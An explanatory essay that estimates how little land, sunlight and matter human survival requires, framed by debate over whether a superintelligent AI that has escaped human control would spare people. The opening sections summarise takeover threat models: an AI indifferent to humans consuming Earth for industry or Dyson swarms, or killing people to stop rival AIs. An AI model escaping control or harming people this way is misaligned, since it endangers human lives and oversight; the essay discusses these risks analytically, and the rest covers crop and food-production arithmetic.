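# How small a share of Earth's land, sunlight and matter human survival requires

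## The claim that human survival costs too little to matter

A person who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day uses food energy at an average rate of about 102 watts, which is their metabolic power. For the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive, this adds up to about 840 gigawatts (own calculation). The sunlight reaching Earth delivers some 200,000 times as much power. Feeding people takes much more energy than the food contains, because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them, and people also need water, materials and warmth. These needs still look small beside what the solar system contains, and this has become the basis of an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The argument supposes that such an AI has escaped human control and can do as it likes with Earth's resources, and it concerns whether the AI would bother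 to take the little that people live on.

Some writers expect AIs to leave humans the resources they need because far more are available in space. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reported that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, told a summit that year that AIs will notice that most resources are in space and that Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) predicted that AIs would leave Earth for good because they could expand into the rest of the universe. In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi grants that humans and AIs now compete for land but calls the competition temporary, since machines will find better energy in space. The economist Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), he argues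 that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself content with a finite amount, and would then have no use for endless water, energy or land.

Others agree that human survival requires only a tiny share of the available resources but deny that an AI would therefore spare it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies to effective accelerationists ("e/accs"), who want AI development to go faster. He argues that an AI that collects all the Sun's light except Earth's portion ends up with slightly less than one that collects all of it, and that a billionaire's wealth is no reason to expect him to give you $77. When a listener of the podcast Bankless asked why an AI could not fly off and leave people alone, Yudkowsky answered, according to the *Transcript* of the session, that it could if it wanted to, but that using nearby resources first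 would let it start colonising the universe a little earlier. Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the AI need not choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because it can harvest both. Schmidhuber's own speech also gives the optimists some reason for concern. He said of the sunlight now escaping into space that "it's not going to stay like that", and machinery on the scale needed to catch it would disturb Earth's surroundings.

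### Indifference and hostility

An indifferent AI has goals that give no weight to whether people live. Yudkowsky's standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Caplan (2016) quotes him as saying that the AI does not hate people, but they are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips. Leaving people alive would therefore mean making fewer paperclips.

A hostile AI wants people dead, or wants something done to them that amounts to death, and would give up resources to achieve it. It would dig survivors out of a bunker even if that used more resources than it gained, so needing very little would not protect people from it. An indifferent AI would never devote resources to killing for its own sake. The deaths it causes are mostly side effects of covering farmland, shading the planet or heating the oceans. How it treats people therefore depends on the resources it would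 gain or give up, which is why the size of the human share matters at all.

An AI that is indifferent to people could still kill them deliberately, though. Soares points out that a species which has just built one superintelligence might build another, and an AI could remove people to prevent that. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of extinction is about 15% through industrial expansion (the rapid growth of mines, factories, power plants and computers run by AIs) and about 4% through an active wish to kill people. He calls his notes low-effort and the numbers are guesses, but people who worry about AI commonly rank the two risks in this order.

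An AI that escapes control would not necessarily be indifferent to people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares that if sparing people takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against sparing them would outweigh those resources. Soares answered that his post was about an AI with no such preference, so the two were largely discussing different kinds of AI.

### Dyson swarms

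When Yudkowsky writes of an AI taking all the sunlight, he has in mind a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures most or all of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 as the likely end point of a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing. Popular accounts often describe a solid shell instead. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, quotes Dyson's correction that he meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits", and explains one reason a rigid shell would fail. The gravitational pulls between a star and a uniform sphere around it cancel out, so nothing holds the sphere in place, and a small push would set it drifting until it hit the star. A swarm avoids this problem because each collector has its own orbit.

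The material for a Dyson swarm would come from planets. Dyson imagined spreading Jupiter's mass around the Sun in a layer two to three metres thick, and by 1966 he was arguing that engineers could in principle take planets apart, as *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) recounts. Earth is made of usable material too. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) calculates that collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun could match all human energy use in 2019 by covering less than a ten-trillionth of a sphere around it. A complete swarm makes sense only for a builder that could use about 20 trillion times as much energy as people consume.

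A full swarm could make Earth uninhabitable even if it left the planet its sunlight. Inside Earth's orbit, the swarm would block the light. Outside, it would let the light through but send heat back inwards, warming Earth by 140 K, according to a calculation in Peters (2025), *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, reported in Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters also looked for a compromise and found that a partial structure at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would yield 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 K.

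### The totals, and Earth's share of the Sun's light

The minimum share is the fraction of a stated total needed to keep a stated number of people alive. Naming the total matters a great deal. The same 840 gigawatts of metabolic power is about five millionths of the sunlight that Earth intercepts and about two quadrillionths (2×10⁻¹⁵) of the Sun's output. Four totals are useful, and dividing each by the number of people gives a feel for its size (own calculations):

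| Total | Size | Per person, 8.3 billion people | Per person, 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's land | 149 million km² | 1.8 hectares | 15 km² |
| Sunlight Earth intercepts | 1.7×10¹⁷ W | 20 megawatts | 17 gigawatts |
| Sun's output | 3.8×10²⁶ W | 4.6×10¹⁶ W | 3.8×10¹⁹ W |
| Earth's mass | 6.0×10²⁴ kg | 7.2×10¹⁴ kg | 6.0×10¹⁷ kg |

The land figure includes deserts and ice sheets. The sunlight figure counts all the light reaching the top of the atmosphere, including the light that clouds and ice reflect and the larger part that falls on the sea. Earth's mass is nearly all rock and metal that people will never reach, though an AI that dismantles planets could use it. Earth also has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years.

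The second and third totals are linked by geometry. By the time the Sun's light has travelled a distance *d*, it has spread evenly over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, catches as much of it as a flat disc of area π*r*² would. Its share is the ratio of the two areas:

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{r^2}{4d^2}$$

With *r* at 6,371 km and *d* at 149.6 million km, *r*/*d* is 4.26×10⁻⁵. Its square is 1.81×10⁻⁹, and a quarter of that is 4.5×10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Multiplying the Sun's output by this share gives the 1.7×10¹⁷ watts in the table. Yudkowsky took his figure of 4.54×10⁻¹⁰ from a chatbot and checked only its order of magnitude, but it is right. Anders Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* provides a rough check, giving the area of a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun as around 600 million times Earth's surface area. Earth's disc has a quarter of the area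 of its surface, so the share should be about one part in 2.4 billion.

Earth catches only 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, but a swarm of collectors would have to leave a gap that lets through much more than that to keep Earth in full sunlight. The Sun is much wider than Earth, and rays from every part of its face converge on the planet. Collectors at Mercury's distance would have to keep clear of a patch about 430,000 km in radius, and about 1.4×10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light would pass through it, roughly 30,000 times what Earth catches (own calculation). The patch would also have to follow Earth around its orbit. A second set of collectors farther out could pick up the light that misses Earth, so the unavoidable loss is still 4.5×10⁻¹⁰, though getting down to that figure would take deliberate design.

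### Three ways of keeping people alive

The simplest way to keep humans alive is to leave Earth as it is. People would keep all the land and all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, and the planet's mass would stay in place to hold down the air and oceans. That sunlight is only 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, but leaving Earth alone would rule out heavy industry on the one planet where an AI would already have factories.

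An AI could instead protect part of the surface and build on the rest. The land required then depends on how many people live there and on caloric yield, the edible food energy that a square metre produces in a year. But a reserve shares its air, sea and climate with whatever surrounds it. In his reply to Soares, Christiano thought the by-products of rapid industrialisation wrecking Earth's climate was a more important and more plausible danger than people dying because of a Dyson sphere. If he is right, even a small reserve limits what the AI can do across the whole planet, so protecting a tenth of the land would make the AI give up much more than a tenth of what it would lose by leaving Earth alone.

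Sealed habitats remove that limit because they maintain their own air, water, warmth and food supply. People could live in one on a ruined Earth, whatever the climate outside, or in orbit after Earth was gone. Redwood Research considers an AI that boils the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, and ranks that option as less demanding than preserving Earth. It ranks keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains, as less demanding still. Uploads need no farmland or air, and many people would not count a copy as their own survival, so estimates of what living bodies require don't cover them.

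Habitats use few resources, but somebody has to build them. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* pointed out that oxygen and food are no longer free in an economy that is taking Earth apart, because they have to be manufactured. An AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's life may not be willing to pay for a place in an orbiting cylinder.

People who make claims about how little humans need tend to switch between these options. Yudkowsky's own essay gives both 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light for a sunlit Earth and 800 gigawatts to run every human body. The first is about 200,000 times the second. No real arrangement could use as little as the second, because human bodies can't run directly on electricity, but a sealed habitat would come far closer to it than an untouched planet does.

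### Billions and millions

"Humanity survives" can describe a world in which nearly everyone has died. Ten million people, 0.12% of today's population, would probably be enough to carry on the species. An AI that kept only that many alive would have avoided human extinction while more than 99.8% of people died.

Greenblatt estimates extinction and total deaths separately. He guesses that, given an AI takeover, there is a 25% chance of literal extinction and about half of all living people die in expectation, including deaths in worlds where some survive. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because people would fight back as industry expanded over them, so he considers a remnant of ten million unlikely. Estimating what such a remnant would need is still useful, because it shows how few resources survival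 requires if the aim is to save the species but not most of its members.

The farmland and sealed habitats required scale roughly with the number of people, so providing for 10 million takes about 1/830 of what 8.3 billion need. Leaving Earth untouched means setting aside the whole planet for either number. An AI that cared only slightly about human survival, and only that some humans exist, would therefore have a reason to choose habitats for a few million over a planet for everyone.

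## Land and sunlight needed to feed people with crops

At 102 watts, one person eats about 767,000 kilocalories of food a year. Ten million people together use about 1 gigawatt of food energy, which is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, or 6 billionths of the sunlight that Earth intercepts (own calculations). Everyone now alive uses a combined 840 gigawatts.

Growing a person's food takes far more solar energy than the person uses. According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, about 90 million billion watts of sunlight reach Earth's surface, roughly half of what arrives at the top of the atmosphere. Averaged over land and sea, day and night, this is about 176 watts per square metre, so 0.6 square metres of surface receives, on average, as much energy as one person uses (own calculation). Feeding that person with maize at typical yields takes about 500 times that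 area.

### From sunlight to food

Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, calculated how much of the energy in sunlight could remain after each step of photosynthesis. They made separate calculations for C3 plants, which include wheat, rice, potatoes and soybeans, and C4 plants, which include maize, sorghum and sugar cane. C4 plants concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves before turning it into sugar. The table shows the percentage of the original energy left after each step, for a leaf at 30 °C.

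| Step | C3 plants | C4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight falling on the leaf | 100 | 100 |
| Light of usable wavelengths | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Light the leaf absorbs | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Energy left after blue light's excess turns to heat | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Energy stored in newly made sugar | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Energy left after photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Energy left after the plant's own respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

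More than half of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths that leaves can barely use, much of it infrared. A blue photon carries more energy than a red one, but photosynthesis can't use the extra energy. Making sugar from one molecule of carbon dioxide takes at least eight photons in a C3 plant and twelve in a C4 plant, and most of their energy turns to heat.

C3 plants then lose about half of what remains to photorespiration, which happens because the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide also captures oxygen, and processing the products uses energy. C4 plants avoid this by surrounding the enzyme with carbon dioxide, but doing so means their sugar takes more photons to make. Finally, plants burn some of their sugar to grow and maintain themselves. Zhu and colleagues assume they burn 30%, the low end of the 30% to 60% range for major crops, so their limits of 4.6% and 6.0% are optimistic even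 in theory.

Real crops usually reach about a third of those limits at best. One reason is that bright sunlight delivers more energy than a leaf can process. In dim light a leaf can use more than 80% of the photons it absorbs, but at half of full sunlight it may use only 25%, and in full sunlight less than 10%. In 2002, a soybean field in Illinois under normal farm conditions turned about 1.5% of the sunlight it intercepted into plant matter.

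Yin and Struik (2015), in *Constraints to the potential efficiency of converting solar radiation into phytoenergy*, give somewhat higher figures from a model of well-managed fields, 2.2% for C3 crops and 3.0% for C4 crops. They also note that a typical annual crop stores 1% or less of the light that falls on it during the growing season, which is probably a better guide to the world's farms.

People can eat only part of what a plant stores, and fields spend some of the year with little or nothing growing on them. Zhu and colleagues use a formula that multiplies these losses together:

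$$Y = 0.487 \times S \times \varepsilon_i \times \varepsilon_c \times \varepsilon_p$$

*Y* is the energy in the harvested part of the crop, and *S* is the sunlight that falls on the field during the growing season. The factor 0.487 is the fraction of that light the plants can use, *ε*ᵢ is the fraction of this usable light that the leaves intercept, *ε*꜀ is the fraction of the intercepted energy that the plant stores as plant matter, and *ε*ₚ is the fraction of the plant's energy that ends up in the harvest. For the Illinois soybeans, *ε*ᵢ was 0.89, *ε*꜀ was 0.032 and *ε*ₚ was 0.60. Multiplied together with 0.487, these mean the harvest contained about 0.8% of the energy in the season's sunlight (own calculation).

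Over a whole year the result is much lower. The Illinois field produced 10.6 megajoules of soybeans per square metre, which averages 0.34 watts over twelve months, or about 0.2% of the sunlight on average ground (own calculation). Most of the difference comes from the months without a crop. In the American Midwest, *Miscanthus*, a tall perennial grass, converts light with almost the same efficiency as maize but produces 60% more plant matter because its leaves cover the ground four weeks earlier and stay green four weeks longer. Yin and Struik calculate that even within the season, C3 crops lose about a quarter of their potential because young and dying plants leave part of the ground uncovered.

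*Earth's energy flows II* (2015), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, gives similar overall efficiencies, with about 0.15% of sunlight becoming food in the world's cereal fields. The slides state that their sources are unverified, and their figure of 0.5% for fertilised American maize looks too high. The yield they cite, about 10,000 kilograms per hectare, implies about half that efficiency when measured against a full year's sunlight (own calculation).

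Plants as a whole store much more energy than people eat. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* puts the net rate at which land plants store energy at about 38 terawatts. The 840 gigawatts that people eat is about 2% of that (own calculation). Most of the stored energy goes into wood, stalks and other tough tissue that people can't digest.

Better crops could reduce the area people need, though breeders have already made the easier gains. Average rice yields in China rose from 5.4 to 6.4 tonnes per hectare between 1987 and 1997, then showed no clear increase over the next ten years, which suggests that yields are hard to keep raising by the old methods. Modern varieties already intercept most of the light available during their season and put about as much of their energy into grain as they can, so Zhu and colleagues expect further increases to come from better photosynthesis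 or longer seasons. They think improved photosynthesis could more than double the potential yield of major crops.

### The area one person needs

Caloric yield already includes all these losses, so it leads directly to an area. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, calculated average yields for nine major crops from national harvests between 2017 and 2019. They counted only the edible part and assumed one crop a year. Dividing a person's 767,000 kilocalories by their yields gives the following areas (own calculations):

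| Crop | Yield (kcal per m² per year) | Area per person | 8.3 billion people | 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar beet | 4,520 | 170 m² | 1.4 million km² (0.9% of land) | 1,700 km² (0.0011%) |
| Maize | 2,640 | 290 m² | 2.4 million km² (1.6%) | 2,900 km² (0.0019%) |
| Potatoes | 1,680 | 460 m² | 3.8 million km² (2.5%) | 4,600 km² (0.0031%) |
| Rice | 1,450 | 530 m² | 4.4 million km² (2.9%) | 5,300 km² (0.0035%) |
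| Wheat | 1,390 | 550 m² | 4.6 million km² (3.1%) | 5,500 km² (0.0037%) |
| Soybeans | 1,010 | 760 m² | 6.3 million km² (4.2%) | 7,600 km² (0.0051%) |

Growing enough maize for all 8.3 billion people would require an area about the size of Algeria, and growing enough for 10 million would require an area slightly larger than Luxembourg. The fields for 8.3 billion people would cover only about 0.5% of Earth's surface, including the oceans, and receive roughly the same share of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. That sunlight is about a thousand times the metabolic power of the people the fields feed, but only about 2×10⁻¹² of the Sun's output. The fields for 10 million people would receive about 6 millionths of Earth's sunlight (own calculations).

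These areas are somewhat too small because Leger and colleagues weighted each country's yield by its share of the world harvest, which gives countries with high yields per hectare more weight in the averages. Their totals for maize are 1,133 million tonnes from 195 million hectares, or 5.8 tonnes per hectare. At 3,560 kilocalories per kilogram, that is about 2,070 kilocalories per square metre, and one person would need 370 m² instead of 290 (own calculation). The lower yield is a better guide to ordinary farmland, while the higher yields are closer to what good land and good farming can achieve.

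A single crop doesn't make a complete diet. The smallest area in the table, for sugar beet, is the least realistic because farmers grow the crop mainly for sugar and people rarely eat it as it is. Someone living on 2,100 kilocalories of maize a day would get about 56 grams of protein, while Leger and colleagues assume a person eats 80 grams. Soybeans could supply the missing protein, as well as fat. At Leger and colleagues' yields, about 250 m² of maize and 100 m² of soybeans would provide enough energy and protein, a total of 350 m² compared with 290 m² for maize alone (own calculation). Plant-only diets also tend to be short of vitamin B3 and contain almost no vitamin B12. People would need some fruit and vegetables, which produce fewer calories per square metre than grain, or factory-made vitamins, which take very little land.

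A realistic estimate of the land needed must also include food that is grown but not eaten. The World Resources Institute (WRI, 2019) estimates that 24% of the world's food calories were lost or wasted in 2009, including 6% in handling and storage and 8% among consumers. *Transforming global food system could spare land larger than Africa, scientists say* (Down To Earth) gives a higher total of 33%, with 14% lost after harvest and 19% wasted in shops, restaurants and homes. Farmers also need to save some of the crop for seed and grow a surplus in average years to prevent starvation in bad ones.

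The estimate for the maize and soybean diet can include all of this (own calculations). At average yields, calculated as total harvests divided by total areas, the diet needs about 430 m² per person. Allowing for the institute's 24% loss raises this to about 560 m², a slight overestimate because part of that loss happens in the field and already lowers the reported yields. Adding a quarter for seed and failed harvests brings it to 700 m². The minimum is then 5.8 million km² (3.9% of Earth's land) for 8.3 billion people and 7,000 km² (0.005%) for 10 million.

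The estimate of 700 m² (0.07 hectare) matches a figure that people often quote as the least farmland on which one person can live. The match is partly luck, because the allowance of a quarter is a guess, but it suggests that 0.07 hectare is a sensible figure for a plain, plant-based diet at today's average yields. The physical minimum is lower, since at the American maize yield of 10,000 kilograms per hectare, 210 m² would supply one person's calories before any losses (own calculation).

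Farmers reach such yields with large amounts of fertiliser, and without it they would need several times as much land. The University of Chicago slides put British grain yields around the year 1200 at about 700 kilograms per hectare. At that rate one person would need some 3,300 m², and 8.3 billion people would need 18% of all land. That is far more than farmers now plant with crops, so most of today's population could hardly live on medieval farming. A group of ten million survivors, however, would need only about 33,000 km², slightly more than the area of Belgium, or 0.02% of Earth's land (own calculations).

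### Why farms take up so much more land today

Cropland now covers about 15.6 million km², according to Population Connection's summary of a study on population and biodiversity. That is 10% of Earth's land, or 1,900 m² per person, nearly three times the 700 m² calculated above. Pasture covers even more land. Leger and colleagues estimate that all food production uses more than a third of the land surface, or about 50 million km² and 6,000 m² per person (own calculations).

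Livestock accounts for most of the difference. Our World in Data estimates that animals and their feed crops take up nearly 80% of agricultural land but supply less than 20% of the world's calories. A calorie from livestock therefore uses about 16 times as much land as one from crops eaten directly (own calculation). On average, people also eat more than 102 watts' worth of food, and the vegetables in their diet yield less than grain. According to the University of Chicago slides, these two factors make the area of crops grown for human food about twice what a simple cereal calculation suggests.

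Two-thirds of pasture is unsuitable for growing crops, according to Our World in Data, so giving up livestock would free much more land than it would add to farmland. This limits how much more food people could grow, but it would matter less to an AI looking for somewhere to put factories or solar panels, since dry and stony ground may work just as well for those.

The land needed to feed a person varies greatly with diet, even within one country. *Carrying Capacity of U.S. Agricultural Land* compared ten diets, allowing for losses, processing, animal feed and the kind of land each food requires. The area per person ranged from 0.13 to 1.08 hectares. Feeding everyone alive under these scenarios would take between 7% and 60% of Earth's land (own calculation). Tufts University's *U.S. land capacity for feeding people could expand with dietary changes* (2016) reports that American farmland could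 feed up to 800 million people, twice as many as on current average diets. A vegetarian diet with dairy would feed the most people. The vegan diet would feed fewer than some of the others, probably because it leaves grazing land unused.

Even the diet that uses the least land needs nearly twice the 700 m² estimate, because the researchers were designing diets that Americans might reasonably eat. A survival diet can be much less varied. The Global Education Project's *Arable Land and Population* quotes a larger figure from the ecologist David Pimentel, who says that a diverse diet like that of the United States and Europe requires at least half a hectare of cropland per person. This figure is also not a minimum for survival. At that rate, 8.3 billion people would need 28% of all land (own calculation). The world feeds them with less than half that much cropland, though not all of them eat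 well.

People would therefore have to change what they eat for humanity to need only a few per cent of the land. Feeding everyone takes about a third of all land with present diets and farming, but could take about 4% with mostly plant-based diets. That 4% would have to be among the better farmland.

### The largest population Earth could feed

Researchers have often estimated the maximum number of people Earth could feed. Dividing the present population by that number gives another kind of minimum share, the fraction of the planet's potential food supply that people need. Inverting the maize calculation, for example, gives a maximum of about 510 billion people if all of Earth's land could grow maize at the average yield in the table. The present population of 8.3 billion is 1.6% of that.

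Published estimates of how many people Earth could support vary enormously. *How Many People Can Be Fed on Earth?* (Heilig, 1993) collects some of them. The lowest, by Frank Pearson and Floyd Harper in 1945, was between 0.9 and 2.8 billion people. In the 1960s Colin Clark calculated that Earth could feed 47 billion people on an American diet or 147 billion on cereals alone. Cesare Marchetti argued in 1978 that a population of 1,000 billion would not be impossible. Heilig thought that technology could easily support 12 to 14 billion, if people applied it with ecological care and within sound economic and social policies.

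Heilig also attributes an estimate of 5.3 billion to P. Buringh and colleagues, citing their 1975 report *Computation of the Absolute Maximum Food Production of the World*. The number is surprisingly low for a report with that title, so it may rest on more restrictive assumptions than an absolute maximum would. The ceilings translate into these shares (own calculations):

| Estimate | Largest population | Share for 8.3 billion people | Share for 10 million people |
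|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson and Harper, 1945 | 0.9–2.8 billion | 300–920% | 0.4–1.1% |
| Buringh and colleagues, 1975 | 5.3 billion | 157% | 0.2% |
| Heilig, 1993 | 12–14 billion | 59–69% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Clark, 1967 | 47–147 billion | 6–18% | 0.007–0.02% |
| Marchetti, 1978 | 1,000 billion | 0.8% | 0.001% |

A share above 100% means that today's population exceeds the estimated ceiling. The world population passed the 1945 ceiling long ago, as yields rose far beyond their level then. Even by the most pessimistic estimate, 10 million people would need only about 1% of the planet's potential food supply.

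The highest ceiling is about 1,100 times the lowest, and a few large differences in assumptions can explain most of that gap. Clark's two figures differ by a factor of three because of diet alone. A United Nations study cited by Heilig found that the soils of developing countries could feed between 3.9 and 32.4 billion people, an eightfold range that depends on how much fertiliser, machinery and other inputs farmers used. Counting all land instead of present cropland adds a factor of nearly ten. Multiplied together, these factors come to roughly 250, and assuming crops get closer to the theoretical limits of photosynthesis could account for the rest (own calculation).

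Counting all land is the least defensible of these choices. Heilig cites World Resources Institute estimates that more than 93% of soils in Southeast Asia have physical or chemical problems that limit farming, as do 82% in Africa and 80% in South America. Farmers can overcome some of these problems with drainage, lime or fertiliser, but maize cannot grow on ice sheets or bare rock, so Earth could not feed the 510 billion people in the maize example.

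Heilig explains the disagreement by comparing Earth's food resources to a flow through a pipe that narrows in steps. Sunlight and photosynthesis set its initial width. Technology narrows it first, followed by damage to soils and ecosystems, economic limits such as a shortage of capital, and social and political conditions, including war and bad farm policy. Counting only the first limit gives a ceiling of tens or hundreds of billions of people, while allowing for all five would give one nearer the present population. Heilig believed that social and political conditions probably restrict food production most, and he knew of no estimate that took all five limits into account.

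Several of these limits would not apply to an AI that had taken control of Earth and chose to feed people. It would not have to persuade farmers to adopt new methods, and wars between countries or badly set grain prices need not hinder it. Soil, water and climate would still limit what it could grow. As long as the climate remained fit for farming, the areas calculated from crop yields are therefore a better guide than Heilig's 59% to 69% to how much land such an AI would have to leave people.

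## Food from solar panels and indoor farms

Solar panels don't need the fertile soil and suitable climate that crops do. A factory can use their electricity to make single-cell protein, a protein-rich food from microbes grown in tanks. Leger and colleagues calculated that this process could turn up to about 0.4% of the sunlight reaching a square metre of land into human food, roughly twice the share that maize delivers over a whole year.

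### From sunlight to protein

The largest energy loss occurs when solar farms turn sunlight into electricity. Leger and colleagues compared the yearly output of 628 large solar farms with the sunlight falling on their whole area. The median farm turned 4.9% of that light into electricity, and the middle of the range ran from about 4.1% to 5.6%. Solar cells reach about 20% in standard tests, but operators leave roughly half the ground uncovered so that the rows don't shade each other. Heat, dirt and electrical equipment cause further losses.

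The electricity then splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and about 70% of the energy ends up in the hydrogen. Bacteria live on the hydrogen and build their cells from carbon dioxide, which machines capture from the air. The cells retain about 32% of the hydrogen's energy. The factory can instead combine the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make methanol. Only 55% of the electrical energy ends up in the methanol, but suitable bacteria retain 45% of the methanol's energy, so the two routes are about equally efficient. To make human food, the factory must also extract the protein and discard the rest of the cell, which leaves about 55% of the cells' energy.

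Some of the electricity has to run the factory instead of making fuel. A kilogram of dry bacteria contains about 20 megajoules. Producing it takes 11 to 16 megajoules to capture carbon dioxide, 5 to 7 for nutrients such as ammonia, and 8 to 16 for stirring and cooling the tanks. Extracting and drying the protein takes another 10 to 21. Multiplying the middle values together gives the percentage of sunlight left after each step (own calculations):

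| Step | Hydrogen route | Methanol route |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on the solar farm | 100 | 100 |
| Electricity | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Electricity left for making fuel | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Energy in the fuel | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Energy in the bacteria | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Energy in the purified protein | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Animal feed can include the whole cell and takes less processing, which raises the result to about 0.8%. This does little to feed people, because animals use up most of the energy in their feed.

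The calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the panels and factories and to make the chemicals that capture carbon dioxide. It also uses bacterial efficiencies measured in laboratory experiments. Leger and colleagues expect these efficiencies to change little in larger tanks, since they depend mostly on the chemistry inside the cell.

### Enough protein for 500 people per hectare

On a site that receives 2,000 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre each year, one hectare used to grow bacteria with solar power would produce about 15 tonnes of protein annually. At 80 grams a day, that is enough protein for more than 500 people, while a hectare of soybeans provides enough for about 40. Solar panels to power water splitting would cover about 6,650 m² of the hectare, those for growing and processing the bacteria 2,400 m², and those for capturing carbon dioxide 900 m², with the factory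 taking up a negligible area.

The advantage is much smaller for calories. Fifteen tonnes of protein per hectare is about 6,000 kilocalories per square metre, so one person would need roughly 130 m² to get all their energy from this food (own calculation). Maize needs 290 m² at the yields Leger and colleagues use. The bacteria's advantage over soybeans in protein is much larger because only about a third of the soybean plant's matter is edible, and only 38% of the bean is protein.

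Feeding all 8.3 billion people at 130 m² each would take 1.1 million km², about the area of Bolivia or 0.7% of Earth's land. That is about 0.2% of Earth's surface, including the oceans, and it receives roughly the same share of Earth's sunlight. Ten million people would need 1,300 km², or 0.0009% of Earth's land (own calculations). These figures don't allow for wasted food.

The result depends less on location than one might expect, because solar farms in sunnier places tend to be less efficient. Hot cells probably cause this by producing a lower voltage. With Leger and colleagues' correction for this effect, a site with half as much sunlight would need about 180 m² per person, while a site with 2,500 kilowatt-hours would need almost exactly the same area as one with 2,000 (own calculations).

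The panels can go in a desert, which frees farmland but uses dry, sunny land that an AI might want for its own panels.

### Why people can't live on protein alone

Someone who got all 2,100 kilocalories from protein would have to eat about 525 grams a day, more than six times the 80 grams that Leger and colleagues assume. The liver can turn only a limited amount of the nitrogen in surplus protein into urea, which is why people who live almost entirely on very lean meat fall ill. Purified protein also lacks the fatty acids that the body cannot make. The 130 m² therefore measures how much food energy the land can produce, and the diet would need other ingredients.

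Eating the whole bacteria would add fats and carbohydrates, but also nucleic acids, the material of DNA and RNA. The body turns these into uric acid, which humans cannot easily break down and can cause gout. Farm animals have an enzyme that breaks it down. Leger and colleagues therefore assume that a factory making human food breaks the cells open and filters out everything except the protein. A process that removed the nucleic acids but kept the fats and carbohydrates would waste less, and its yield could fall between the figures for food and feed.

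Bacterial protein makes more sense as part of a diet. It has a good balance of amino acids, and the bacteria are rich in several B vitamins, including B3. About 20 m² of solar farm would provide all the protein one person needs, or about 160,000 km² for everyone alive. Someone who ate mostly maize would need only 6 m² of solar farm to make up the missing protein. With the 276 m² of maize, this diet would take about 280 m², compared with 350 m² for maize and soybeans, but it would contain less fat (own calculations).

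### Indoor wheat

Indoor farms still grow plants, but under lamps instead of the Sun. Godfray, Poore and Ritchie (2024), in *Opportunities to produce food from substantially less land*, put the world's average outdoor wheat yield at 3 tonnes per hectare. An experimental indoor farm could produce 14 tonnes per hectare per harvest, or 70 tonnes per hectare a year if it ran continuously. At that yearly yield, a person would need about 33 m² of growing area (own calculation).

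Stacking the crop in layers reduces the floor area further. Asseng, Guarin and colleagues (2020), in *Wheat yield potential in controlled-environment vertical farms*, estimated that a ten-layer building could produce 700 to 1,940 tonnes per hectare of ground each year. The lower figure matches ten layers, each with five harvests a year of 14 tonnes per hectare. Asseng and colleagues label it "measured", but *The Impact of a Six-Hour Light–Dark Cycle on Wheat Ear Emergence* explains that they calculated it from earlier results by Monje and Bugbee, so it isn't the output of a working ten-layer farm.

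More recent measurements support the lower figure. In *Positive impact of hydroponics and artificial light on yield and quality*, Bassu, Eichelsbacher and colleagues (2025) grew a dwarf wheat developed by NASA under LEDs, with its roots in a nutrient solution. Their best harvest, from a growing area of only 2.9 m², was equivalent to 15.8 tonnes per hectare after 76 days. The higher figure from Asseng and colleagues would require about 39 tonnes per hectare from every layer at each harvest, assuming five harvests a year (own calculation). Bassu and colleagues think heavier grains could raise their yield to about 22 tonnes of dry grain per hectare.

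Each layer needs its own light, so ten layers use ten times as much electricity as one. The indoor wheat in the best experiment received about 30% less light than the same variety in a field in Sardinia and yielded 3.6 times as much grain. Each kilogram of grain took about 570 megajoules of light, based on the doses that Bassu and colleagues report, and the grain stored about 2.5% of that energy. At that rate, feeding one person would take about 4.1 kilowatts of light, day and night (own calculations). The light intensity stated for the experiment would imply a dose almost 50% higher, so the real requirement may be higher.

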